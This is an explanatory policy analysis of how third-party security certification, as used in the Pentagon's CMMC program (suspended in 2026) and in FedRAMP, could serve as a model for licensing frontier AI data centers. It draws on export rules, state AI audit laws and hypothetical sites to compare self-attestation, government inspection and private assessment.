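# Third-party security certification of contractors as a model for licensing frontier AI data centers

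## What a security license for AI data centers would have to check

A compute license would be a government permission to operate a very large AI computing site. The government could refuse it, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it. The United States appears to have no such general license as of October 2026. An operator needs building permits and a power connection, and a company that ships advanced chips abroad may need an export authorization, but no federal agency decides who may run a very large AI cluster in the country. Pressure for some form of control is growing. In August 2026 the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that states and localities were imposing moratoriums on new data centers and that members of Congress had proposed restrictions and oversight.

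Licensing would apply to the few dozen data centers large enough to train or run the most capable AI models, called frontier facilities here. A license would almost certainly include security conditions, which are hard for a regulator to check remotely. A photograph of a fence, for example, doesn't show whether a night-shift administrator can copy a model onto a laptop. Someone has to inspect the site, and that could be the company itself, a government inspector, or a private firm that the government has agreed to trust.

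The United States already uses private firms to check security on a large scale. Under the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), they check contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military data, although the Pentagon suspended the mandatory part of that checking in July 2026. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), they test cloud services that federal agencies want to buy. A compute license could copy either arrangement or use the same firms.

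### Theft, sabotage and misuse

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model without paying for the training run and without any of the safeguards the developer applies to its own service.

The most detailed US attempt to turn this worry into conditions for a data center is the Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which set terms for exporting advanced AI chips. Its security terms, which CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduce, required operators to keep the weights of advanced models on dedicated devices that no other organization used. Operators also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and limit how fast data could leave through it. If someone could still extract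 the weights within six months under that limit, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface secured against extraction attacks.

Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so a model whose weights fill two terabytes could be copied out in that time at roughly 127 kilobytes a second, about the traffic of one low-resolution video stream. Any interface with a higher cap falls into the stricter class. To check the condition, someone has to find all the interfaces, compare each cap with the size of the weights, read the monitoring logs and then try to push data out faster than the cap allows. A separate question is how capable a thief the site must withstand, and RAND, a US research institute, has published graded security levels for this.

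An attacker could sabotage a model without copying it, by altering training data, firmware or chips to spoil the model or plant a flaw that nobody notices for months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this risk in a draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, which it opened for comment until September 25, 2026. Wiley Rein lists the draft's threats: poisoned training data and pre-trained models, compromised firmware, silent data corruption, weaknesses in AI accelerators, insiders, and interception of traffic when several data centers train one model together over public networks. The diffusion rule addressed some of these threats by requiring operators to install software and hardware mechanisms that detect tampering, keep a chain of custody for chips in transit, and run a program against insider threats.

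Misuse of the cluster is a different problem because the person misusing it may be a paying customer, whom locks and firewalls do little to stop. When the Commerce Department opened a program for trusted foreign data centers in October 2024, it explained in the Federal Register (2024) that advanced models could lower the barrier to developing cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that foreign adversaries wanted the computing power for military purposes. It therefore asked applicants for a list of current and potential customers, and for a technology control plan describing how much computing power each end use requires. An assessor who is good at testing networks may not be good at judging whether an applicant has been honest about its customers, so a license that covered all of these dangers would need assessors with quite different skills.

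### Three ways to check a condition

Each license condition is only as useful as the check behind it, because an operator that skipped the required work can send the regulator the same form as one that did it. There are three basic ways to check compliance.

In self-attestation, a company states that it meets a security standard, and no one outside the company checks. In a government inspection, public officials examine the site. In a third-party assessment, an organization other than the company or the government does the check.

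Suppose an invented site called Tamarack, a frontier facility somewhere in the Midwest, applies for a compute license. One condition is the cap on data leaving the storage that holds the weights. The three methods would produce different paperwork:

| Method | Who tests the cap at Tamarack | Who signs | What the regulator receives | Who pays for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Tamarack's own security staff, if anyone | A company executive | A signed statement of compliance | Tamarack |
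| Government inspection | Officials from the licensing agency or another agency | The lead inspector | An inspection report, with the evidence behind it | The government, perhaps through a license fee |
| Third-party assessment | Staff of a private firm with official recognition | The firm's lead assessor | A certificate, with or without the full report | Usually Tamarack |

Suppose an engineer added a backup link to the weight storage two years ago, the link has no cap, and everyone has forgotten it. Under self-attestation, the team that forgot the link also supplies the facts for the executive's statement, so the executive may sign in good faith. An inspector could find the link if the agency employs people who understand such networks and can spare them for a week. An outside assessor could also find it, but Tamarack chose the assessor and will choose again next year.

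Real schemes mix the methods. An operator might attest every year, hire an assessor every third year, and be subject to unannounced inspections by officials. Evaluating a scheme requires knowing which check applies to each condition, because the most important conditions are often checked differently from the rest.

### The chain behind a certificate

Under third-party assessment, a regulator relies on people it does not employ. For that to be reasonable, a scheme needs several parties, each vouching for something.

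The process starts with a standard, a written list of requirements specific enough that two competent assessors would reach the same verdict. An accreditation body then decides which firms are competent and independent enough to carry out assessments, and formally accredits them. An accredited firm examines Tamarack against the standard and, if Tamarack meets it, issues a certificate. The regulator accepts the certificate as evidence and grants the license.

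A certified company has been checked by an outside firm, and an accredited firm has been vetted to do that checking, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Tamarack would hold a certificate, and the firm that issued it would hold an accreditation. The distinction matters because a company can hold a genuine certificate from a firm that nobody has vetted.

Certification can fail at any point in the chain, and the certificate looks the same whichever part has failed. If the standard leaves out sabotage, an honest and skilled assessor will certify a site that has no protection against it. If the accreditation body is lax, it will approve assessors who can't apply a strict standard. And a regulator that files certificates without reading the assessors' reports won't learn of a forgotten backup link, even if the assessor mentions it.

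The standard for AI data centers is not ready. NIST's draft is voluntary for the private sector and meant to lay the groundwork for later guidelines. It covers the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and data storage. It leaves out the site perimeter, the buildings, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel, which NIST intends to treat in a related initiative. An assessor could use the draft to check Tamarack's storage network, but not its guards or cooling plant. Wiley Rein expects the document to gain force over time, as earlier NIST publications have. For example, SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, became binding on federal contractors and cloud services through procurement rules and FedRAMP.

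### What export rules already require of data centers

The closest thing to a compute license in US law is the "validated end-user" authorization, which lets an approved foreign buyer receive controlled goods without a separate export license for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has long offered it. In October 2024 BIS extended it to data centers in countries where advanced AI chips need an export license, except those in Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China.

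An applicant describes its physical and digital security at each location, its procedures for employee access, its plans for logging and incident response, its network architecture and its supply chain controls. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviews the application. The host country's government must also assure the US government that the technology will be used safely and securely. If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter stating what the site may receive and under what conditions, which BIS tailors to the risks of the case. According to BIS, the site is then listed in the export regulations by name and location.

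This arrangement resembles a facility license, and the government does the verification itself, with no accredited private assessor required. The applicant describes itself in writing and must sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations as of June 2026. After approval, the data center reports to BIS twice a year. The quality of the check depends on how often officials visit, since the 2024 rule lists inspection "as necessary" as one example of a condition.

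The January 2025 diffusion rule kept this framework and added a private assessor. The regulation required a data center to meet NIST SP 800-53 in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High," the most demanding set of requirements in the government process that clears cloud services for federal use. The data center did not have to obtain a FedRAMP authorization, although BIS's own summary describes the requirement as "compliance with FedRAMP High for chips and data security." It also had to meet nine further controls from SP 800-53, including continuous guards and attempts to break into the building as part of penetration testing. A third-party assessment organization (3PAO), the type of private firm that tests cloud services for FedRAMP, had to attest to compliance every year, and the operator had to make the attestation available to BIS.

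BIS thus used FedRAMP's requirements and assessors but not its authorization decision. It also relied on FedRAMP's vetting of assessors. A 3PAO qualified only if it was accredited, was recognized by the FedRAMP program office, and had already completed the certification of a cloud provider at the High level. This design saves work for a regulator with no assessors of its own, because the accreditation body and the list of firms already exist.

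The annual attestation, however, covered only part of the conditions. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the 3PAO attests to the SP 800-53 requirements, which are general-purpose cybersecurity controls. The conditions written specifically to stop the theft of an AI model (rate caps on weight interfaces, dedicated storage devices, chain of custody for chips and staff vetting) are in other paragraphs, which don't require an outside assessor. For those, the operator had to monitor itself, notify BIS of any lapse, keep records for five years and cooperate when BIS audited its records and facilities. This split may simply reflect what 3PAOs know how to test, but it is odd, and anyone drafting a compute license from this text should notice it. The penalty was strong, since an operator that broke the terms could lose its status worldwide, along with chip allocations and export licenses.

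The arrangement has almost no record to learn from. BIS (2025) gave operators until January 15, 2026 to comply with the paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific security and personnel. By February 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis was describing the whole rule as under a policy of nonenforcement. Its *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned clients that this or a later administration could reverse that policy. An unofficial copy of the federal regulations still contained the rule's text in late August 2026, although people often describe the rule as rescinded. Morgan Lewis adds that the administration has applied many of the same controls and know-your-customer requirements through bilateral deals and in individual cases.

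Both programs regulate exports. Tamarack, which buys its chips from a US supplier and installs them in the Midwest, would need neither authorization.

### State laws that put auditors on developers

State legislatures have gone further on outside checks in 2026, but their laws bind the companies that build AI models. A developer may rent its computing power from someone else, and one data center may host several developers. A rule for developers therefore covers whoever owns the weights, but not necessarily the operator who controls the doors, the network and the hardware. A rule for facilities would cover that operator. NIST's draft makes security in a shared data center the joint responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on the operators.

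Illinois has the strictest of these laws. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first law to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Another firm, Cooley, reads it as a move from self-reported compliance to third-party verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers," companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

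The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text that one chamber had approved), requires such a developer to publish a framework from January 1, 2028. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied with the Act's framework requirements. It pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may restrict note-taking and insist on review at its own premises. These restrictions make sense because an auditor's notes on how a company guards its weights would be very useful to a thief, a concern that applies even more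 to frontier facilities. However, they also make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work afterwards.

The Illinois audit lacks two parts of the chain described above. It has no common technical standard for how well weights should be guarded, because each developer writes its own framework. It also has no accreditation body to vet auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but the developer hiring the auditor judges that, at least initially. The developer has some reason to choose carefully, because the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

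The same Act has a registration requirement that resembles a license but includes no security test. From the start of 2027, a large frontier developer must have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file with the state before it can build, release or run a frontier model in Illinois. According to Morrison Foerster, the statement consists of business names, office addresses, beneficial owners and contact points, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

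One clause of the Illinois Act could shape a future federal scheme. A developer can satisfy parts of the Act by complying with an equivalent federal regime that the state has designated, but only if that regime also requires independent third-party audits. A federal compute license that relied entirely on government inspectors would apparently not qualify.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set out how it will designate "independent verification organizations," auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their technical staff, how they handle conflicts of interest, and their independence from the companies they assess, which may pay them at market rates. It must also write procedures for suspending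 or dropping a designated auditor, and must consider grounds that include misstatements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in the auditor's own cybersecurity.

This is effectively accreditation, but the law does not require any developer or operator to use such an organization. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework." A company might still want the audit because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognized standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

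The companion bill, AB 1405, makes auditors register. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date an unregistered person may not sell or conduct audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor. A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Registration is a weaker requirement than accreditation because it identifies auditors without showing how good they are.

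Illinois will thus require audits but won't vet the auditors, while California will vet auditors but leave the audits optional. Even if a state did both, its audits would check a developer's procedures and would cover the data center only where those procedures mention it.

### The White House accord

The newest federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Like the state laws, it applies to companies rather than data centers, although some of the signatories also run very large data centers. The accord has the form of a third-party check, but NDTV Profit described it as voluntary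 and legally unenforceable, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would not lose any permission to operate.

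## How the Pentagon's contractor certification works and why it was suspended

A company without the CMMC status that a contract requires cannot win that contract, a consequence the White House accord lacks. The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors at GAO. These companies range from aircraft makers to family machine shops, and they often keep sensitive military data on their own computers, where foreign governments try to steal it.

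The Pentagon has required contractors to protect that data since 2016. CMMC added checks on whether they were meeting the existing requirements, after the Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not do so consistently. For most firms, it added no new security requirements.

### The data decides the level

Federal contract information (FCI) is nonpublic information, such as a delivery schedule, that a company receives from the government or produces for it under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as an engineering drawing of a weapon part, is more sensitive, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for controls on who handles it.

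Harlan Tool, a hypothetical machine shop with forty employees, wants a contract to make brackets for a missile launcher. If the job involved only purchase orders and schedules, Harlan would need Level 1. The brackets come with controlled drawings, so it needs Level 2, and because the drawings concern defense, an outside firm has to do the assessment. The officials buying the launcher choose the level, and a contracting officer writes it into the call for bids. Harlan must reach that level by the time of the award. If it sends the drawings to another firm for heat treatment, that firm has to protect them too.

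The table sets the program rule beside what contracts may require since the suspension.

| Level | Data | Requirements | Assessor under the program rule | Since July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 | The company itself, every year | No change |
| 2 | CUI that is not defense-related | 110 | The company itself, every three years | No change |
| 2 | Defense-related CUI | 110 | A private C3PAO, every three years | The company itself, every three years |
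| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years | No Level 3 certification |

The Level 1 requirements are basic precautions, such as limiting accounts to authorized users and escorting visitors. The 110 requirements at Level 2 come from NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 and include multifactor login, encryption, logging and an incident response plan. Level 3 keeps those 110 and adds 24 of the 35 requirements in another NIST document, SP 800-172. NIST wrote SP 800-172 to counter advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who get into a network and stay there.

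A Level 2 or Level 3 status lasts three years. After each assessment, and again every year, a senior company representative called the affirming official must declare that the company has implemented the requirements for its level and will maintain them. The declaration goes into a Pentagon database of suppliers, and the status lapses if one is missed. The assessment covers the network only as it stood during the visit, but the declaration also covers later changes to servers and staff. A knowingly false declaration can lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act.

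Nobody outside the company has to inspect its network during the three years between assessments. That may be tolerable for a machine shop whose equipment seldom changes, but an AI data center can install a new generation of chips in that time.

### How the scoring works

A contractor starts a Level 2 assessment with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much harm the gap could do. A 5-point gap could let an intruder exploit the network or steal CUI, while a 1-point gap has a limited or indirect effect. The scoring rules are in 32 CFR Part 170, the regulation that established the program.

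A company gets no credit for partly meeting a requirement, except for multifactor login and encryption, where it loses 3 points instead of 5 for a partial version. NIST's assessment guide splits the 110 requirements into 320 smaller checks, and a company that fails one check fails the whole requirement it belongs to.

Suppose Harlan's assessor finds six gaps:

- Multifactor login covers administrators and people connecting from outside, but not the staff on the shop floor (3 points).
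- The software that encrypts the drawings lacks the federal validation for cryptography (3 points).
- Screens don't lock when idle, staff can reuse old passwords, no security notice appears at login, and the servers' clocks disagree (1 point each).

Harlan meets 104 of the 110 requirements and scores 110 − 3 − 3 − 4 = 100.

The regulation lets a company with gaps obtain a conditional status if it scores at least 80 percent of the maximum, which is 88, and commits to a written plan for fixing what remains. Harlan is well above 88 and still doesn't qualify. The plan may contain only 1-point gaps, with an exception for a 3-point encryption gap like Harlan's, so the login problem has to be fixed before any status is possible. (A few 1-point requirements can't wait either, such as escorting visitors and logging who enters the building.)

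With the login fixed, the score rises to 103 and Harlan gets its conditional status. It then has 180 days to close the other five gaps and have the assessor confirm the repairs, or the conditional status expires. The same deadline applies to the self-assessments that remain in force, according to *About CMMC*, a page from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). The three-year term runs from the date of the conditional status, so slow repairs don't extend it.

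Scores can fall as low as −203. A company that meets 85 of the 110 requirements but misses 25 worth 5 points each scores 110 − 125 = −15. If a company has no written security plan describing its network, the assessor can't complete the assessment.

To get a final certificate, a company must meet every applicable requirement, apart from narrow exceptions, so the points matter mainly while it is still making repairs. A licensing agency that borrowed the method would have to set its own weights. At Tamarack, the forgotten backup link with no rate cap breaks one condition out of perhaps a hundred. Whether the site could operate for six months with that link in place would depend on whether the agency had weighted that condition at 1 point or 5.

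### Who issues the certificate

The Cyber AB, a nonprofit, authorizes and accredits the C3PAOs. It started in 2020 as the CMMC Accreditation Body and adopted its current trading name in 2022. The Pentagon pays it nothing under their contract. A related organization certifies the individuals who carry out assessments, either as certified professionals or, at a higher grade, as certified assessors, who judge whether contractors meet Level 2 requirements.

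Harlan would choose and hire a C3PAO, much as it would an accounting firm. The C3PAO sends a team led by a certified assessor, which reads the security plan, interviews staff and tests the controls. If Harlan passes, the C3PAO issues the certificate without needing Pentagon approval. If Harlan disputes a failed assessment, it appeals to the C3PAO and then to The Cyber AB, whose decision is final.

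In the process described for Tamarack, a regulator used the certificate as evidence in deciding whether to grant a license. CMMC has no comparable decision about the individual company's security. The contracting officer only checks that the bidder holds the required status, so a mistake by the C3PAO affects the contract award unless somebody has a reason to look again.

The government still keeps some control. A program office under the Pentagon's chief information officer sets the requirements for accreditation, training and assessment. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), a team of government assessors in the Defense Contract Management Agency, carries out Level 3 assessments and issues the certificates. DIBCAC also tests the computer systems of The Cyber AB and of every firm that wants to become a C3PAO against the Level 2 requirements. This is sensible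 because a C3PAO's files describe security weaknesses at military suppliers. The regulation also allows DIBCAC to reassess a company that already has a certificate, and its result overrides the private assessor's.

Private firms do most of the assessments, while officials assess the most sensitive cases and check the private firms' own security. A licensing agency could divide the work the same way, but it would first have to decide whether any frontier data center falls outside the most sensitive group.

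### From launch to suspension

In section 1648 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress required the Pentagon to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors by February 1, 2020 (Federal Register, 2024). The Pentagon announced the resulting program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), early that year and published an interim contract rule in September.

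Companies objected to the scheme's complexity, its number of requirements and, above all, the cost of independent assessments. Many of the complaints came from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defense supply base. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version, CMMC 2.0. Eric Crusius, a government contracts lawyer, expected it to sharply reduce the number of companies needing outside assessments, according to Holland & Knight's *Pentagon Strips Down CMMC Program to Streamline Industry Cyber Assessments* (2021). Firms without CUI would only have to assess themselves once a year.

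Putting the new version into law took another four years and two regulations. The first, Part 170, established the program. It was published on October 15, 2024, and took effect that December. The second, published in the Federal Register (2025) on September 10, 2025, allowed contracting officers to write CMMC into contracts. It took effect on November 10, 2025, and began a planned three-year rollout.

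Phase 1 began that day and relied on self-assessments. Phase 2, due on November 10, 2026, would have brought in third-party certification. Phase 3 was to follow in November 2027, and Phase 4 was to complete the rollout.

The Pentagon announced the suspension of Phase 2 on July 13, 2026, four months before its start. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, had signed the memorandum three days earlier. The memorandum also halted Phases 3 and 4 and ordered a 60-day review, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. The general requirement for outside certification, which companies had argued over since 2020, never took effect.

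An acquisition memo of September 3 ordered contracting officers to remove every CMMC requirement for a third-party assessment. The memo is a class deviation, an authorized departure from the procurement regulations for a whole category of contracts. Reversing a class deviation takes more than lifting a suspension, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). The timing is curious because the review that was supposed to decide the program's future still had eight days to run.

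### What the suspension left in place

Contractors must still safeguard CUI under the existing contract clause and complete the Phase 1 self-assessments with their annual affirmations. The department says it will also carry out "select government-led assessments." Unlike in Level 3 certification, officials choose which companies to examine, and no contract depends on a certificate. The suspension covers both government-led and private certification, as NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) points out.

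As a practical benchmark, the Pentagon is using a top-ten list of basic standards for office and industrial systems called "Brilliant at the Basics," according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements Launches 60 Day Review* (2026). The Pentagon has suspended third-party assessment but kept the other two ways to check a condition, self-attestation and government inspection.

Observers disagree about how much of CMMC is left. McGuireWoods, a law firm, interprets the department's signals as reform rather than elimination. Defense One judges in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* that the department "essentially ended" the program. Part 170 has not been repealed, and the department still tells contractors to stay ready. But CMMC without outside assessors comes close to the self-reporting it was created to replace,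 so Defense One has the stronger argument as far as third-party checks are concerned.

Private demand has partly replaced the suspended requirement. C3PAOs were still scheduling and performing assessments after the announcement, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. One reason is that large contractors want certificates from their suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 Redspin survey in which only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for subcontractors, and 39.5 percent were undecided. Of all respondents, 78.2 percent were still working toward certification or already held a Level 2 certificate.

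Redspin performs CMMC assessments, so it benefits from the impression that all contractors are still pursuing certification, and firms that had given up on it may have been less likely to respond. Still, the figures for prime contractors suggest that some large buyers value an outside check even when the government doesn't ask for one. A frontier AI data center may not have a similar buyer.

### The Pentagon's reasons and the cost to small firms

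Davies gave the reasons for the suspension in the department's news story, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026). She said that compliance costs and paperwork were too heavy, especially for small businesses, and were driving them away from military work. The department also wanted to produce weapons faster and attract companies new to defense, and there were too few assessors to complete the necessary evaluations by November. GAO had warned about the assessor shortage in March, when it found that the Pentagon had not documented how it would cope if private assessors could not meet demand.

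Time or money might fix the shortage, but the complaint about cost would remain. When the Pentagon announced the 2021 redesign, it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, testified before a House Small Business subcommittee on November 18, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Lattie said the company had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any fixes.

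Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, put the assessor's fee alone at $35,000 to $60,000, according to 商傳媒's *五角大廈資安合規成本上看35萬美元 美國小型承包商叫苦* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of American coverage. The article also mentions an internal US government estimate that full compliance costs a contractor at least $350,000.

These numbers weaken the case for suspending certification to save money. If full compliance costs at least $350,000, a $60,000 fee is at most about a sixth of the total. The rest pays for security measures and documentation, and contractors must still protect the data. Some of the documentation exists mainly to satisfy an assessor, so the true saving is larger than the fee. But a company that saves most of the $350,000 is probably leaving out security work that its contracts require, which assessors were supposed to catch. The figures are rough, since they come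 from a few witnesses and a second-hand report of an internal estimate.

Vendors argue that compliance needn't be so expensive. PreVeil, which sells encrypted file storage and email to more than 3,000 small and medium defense contractors, told the Pentagon that its product costs under $10,000 per company per year. PreVeil has a commercial interest in this claim, and the price doesn't include an assessment. Still, it illustrates how much the cost depends on whether a firm must secure its whole network or can keep sensitive data in one small, well-protected part of it.

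The cost argument is weak for frontier facilities, because an operator that spends billions of dollars on a site will not give up the business over an assessor's fee of $60,000, or even several million. A compute license would face the same shortage of assessors, and it might raise the same concern about speed if operators had to wait before switching on new equipment.

### What the reform review has produced

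The CMMC Reform Task Force began work within days of the announcement. Its members come from the Pentagon's offices for acquisition, intelligence, information technology, legal affairs, public affairs and legislative affairs, and from the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the White House. Davies declined to name them but promised to publish their report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026).

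The department also invited industry comments until August 14. It asked what drives costs, which NIST requirements meaningfully reduce risk, and whether it could give credit for commercial security tools and managed services instead of assessing companies separately. The questions leaned somewhat toward self-reporting. As quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms inside the government, the department wanted views on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities."

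More than 1,100 responses arrived, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That majority is limited evidence of wider support, because firms burdened by the program had the most reason to respond. The count also gives a group's response the same weight as a single firm's, and DefenseScoop noted that some responses came from groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance.

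In its response, the Cyber AB defended private verification and called the program's market-based approach the opposite of bureaucracy. It also supported changes that would cut unnecessary cost, duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements. Because the Cyber AB's own role depends on the outcome, its admission that interpretations are inconsistent is especially useful. A certificate loses value if two assessors can read the same requirement differently.

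Davies's more basic objection is that the program should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments that capture a single point in time. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but it doesn't count in favor of the interim arrangement. A self-assessment every three years has the same limitation, and the contractor doing it has an interest in the result.

By late October the task force had outlined several short-term and medium-term steps to deal with long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Its best-reported finding concerns how the government labels its data. Lattie told the House hearing that the task force, like him, had concluded that clearer marking of CUI had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. He said officials label too much as CUI or label it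 inconsistently, so firms secure whole data packages when only a small part needs protection. In August the SBA's advocacy office had similarly urged the Pentagon to establish which contracts really involve CUI before imposing CMMC on them.

Giddens described the same problem in machine shops. A shop may need a specialist to heat-treat a part, and the specialist needs the drawing. Blacking out the controlled portions would make the drawing unusable. If the specialist can't meet the security requirements, the shop may lose its supplier. She asked the agencies to mark data accurately at the source and to let subcontractors question the government directly, with a deadline for the answer. Witnesses also proposed secure online workspaces, where small suppliers could use the drawings without building their own protected systems. Giddens noted that shops would still need some printed copies.

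The witnesses whose firms bear the costs did not ask for weaker security. "The answer is not to lower the bar; the threat is real," Lattie said. He wanted the Pentagon to apply the requirements to fewer companies and less data.

That remedy would not settle who checks the companies that remain. 商傳媒 reported on November 26 that the Pentagon had still not said when the review would end. Congress is preparing for more than one result. MeriTalk's *House Passes Small Business Cybersecurity, Foreign Threats Bills* reports that a bill the House passed on November 11 would have the SBA help small firms comply with CMMC's requirements "or those of a successor program." Lawmakers are also discussing a fund in the annual defense bill to help small companies pay for CMMC certification, which suggests they do not expect outside assessments to end permanently.

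## How FedRAMP authorizes cloud services

The Pentagon removed private assessors from its contracts in 2026, but federal agencies still rely on them when they buy cloud services, meaning software and storage that run on a provider's computers. FedRAMP sets the terms for those purchases. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, a 2011 memorandum called for consistent, independent assessments of cloud providers and introduced the name "third-party assessment organizations" (3PAOs). Before then, each agency had to examine the security of any service it wanted from scratch. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, runs the program under policy from the White House budget office (OMB). Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022.

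### Baselines and the system boundary

FedRAMP's checks are stricter for services whose failure could do more damage. Until May 2026, FedRAMP rated a service Low if a leak, a corrupted file or an outage would do an agency limited harm, Moderate if the harm would be serious, and High if it would be severe or catastrophic. The most harmful of these failures set the rating, so a service that held only public maps could still be rated High if firefighters needed it during an emergency.

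Each level has a baseline, a list of controls that FedRAMP selected from NIST SP 800-53. FedRAMP (2026) lists 155 controls for the former Low level and 322 for the former Moderate level, and the High baseline had 410 before the 2026 rules. A Low service must keep visitor records for its buildings. Moderate adds intrusion alarms, staged attacks by a red team, and analysis of outgoing traffic for signs that someone is smuggling data out. High adds a comparison of computer logs with the physical monitoring of the site. The traffic analysis is the closest control in the baselines to the cap on Tamarack's weight storage, but it doesn't limit how fast data may leave.

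The provider also has to draw a boundary around the machines, software and people that the assessment will cover. The assessor tests what is inside the boundary, so leaving something out, deliberately or by mistake, makes the assessment easier. If Tamarack's engineers left the old backup link off the boundary diagram, an assessor who worked from the diagram would not test the link.

### One service, from first contact to authorization

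Suppose that in 2024 Larkspur, a hypothetical document-sharing and editing service, offered its product to a federal agency that manages public land. The agency agreed to act as sponsor, meaning its staff would see the security review through to a decision. Because the documents would include personnel files and contract disputes, they chose the Moderate level.

Larkspur rented space from a large host that already had a FedRAMP authorization instead of running its own data centers. It could inherit the host's controls, such as guards, doors and backup power, and concentrate on its own software and staff. Some companies sell this arrangement. Knox Systems runs a certified environment for other firms' products and has brought more than 50 companies through FedRAMP since May 2025, according to IT Brew's *Meet the startup helping businesses get FedRAMP certified*. Its chief executive, Irina Denisenko,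 compares it to a high-rise where newcomers can rent a floor instead of building their own house.

Larkspur then wrote a system security plan, several hundred pages long, that explained how it met each control and which controls it inherited or left to the customer. It hired a 3PAO, which wrote a security assessment plan setting out what it would test and how. The testers interviewed engineers, examined settings, scanned for known flaws and tried to break in. Their security assessment report listed and rated the risk of every weakness they found, and ended with a recommendation to the agency.

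Suppose testers find that two former administrators at Larkspur, a hypothetical cloud provider, still have working accounts and that a group of servers lacks recent updates. Larkspur deletes the accounts at once. The updates need testing first, so Larkspur lists them in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which records each open weakness and the deadline for fixing it. Under FedRAMP's long-standing rules, a provider had 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one.

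All of this went to the agency's authorizing official, a senior manager with the power to accept risk on the agency's behalf. This official could refuse, demand more repairs, or sign an authorization to operate (ATO). FedRAMP required the signed letter to come from the agency itself, over official government channels. After reviewing the package, FedRAMP listed Larkspur on its public marketplace.

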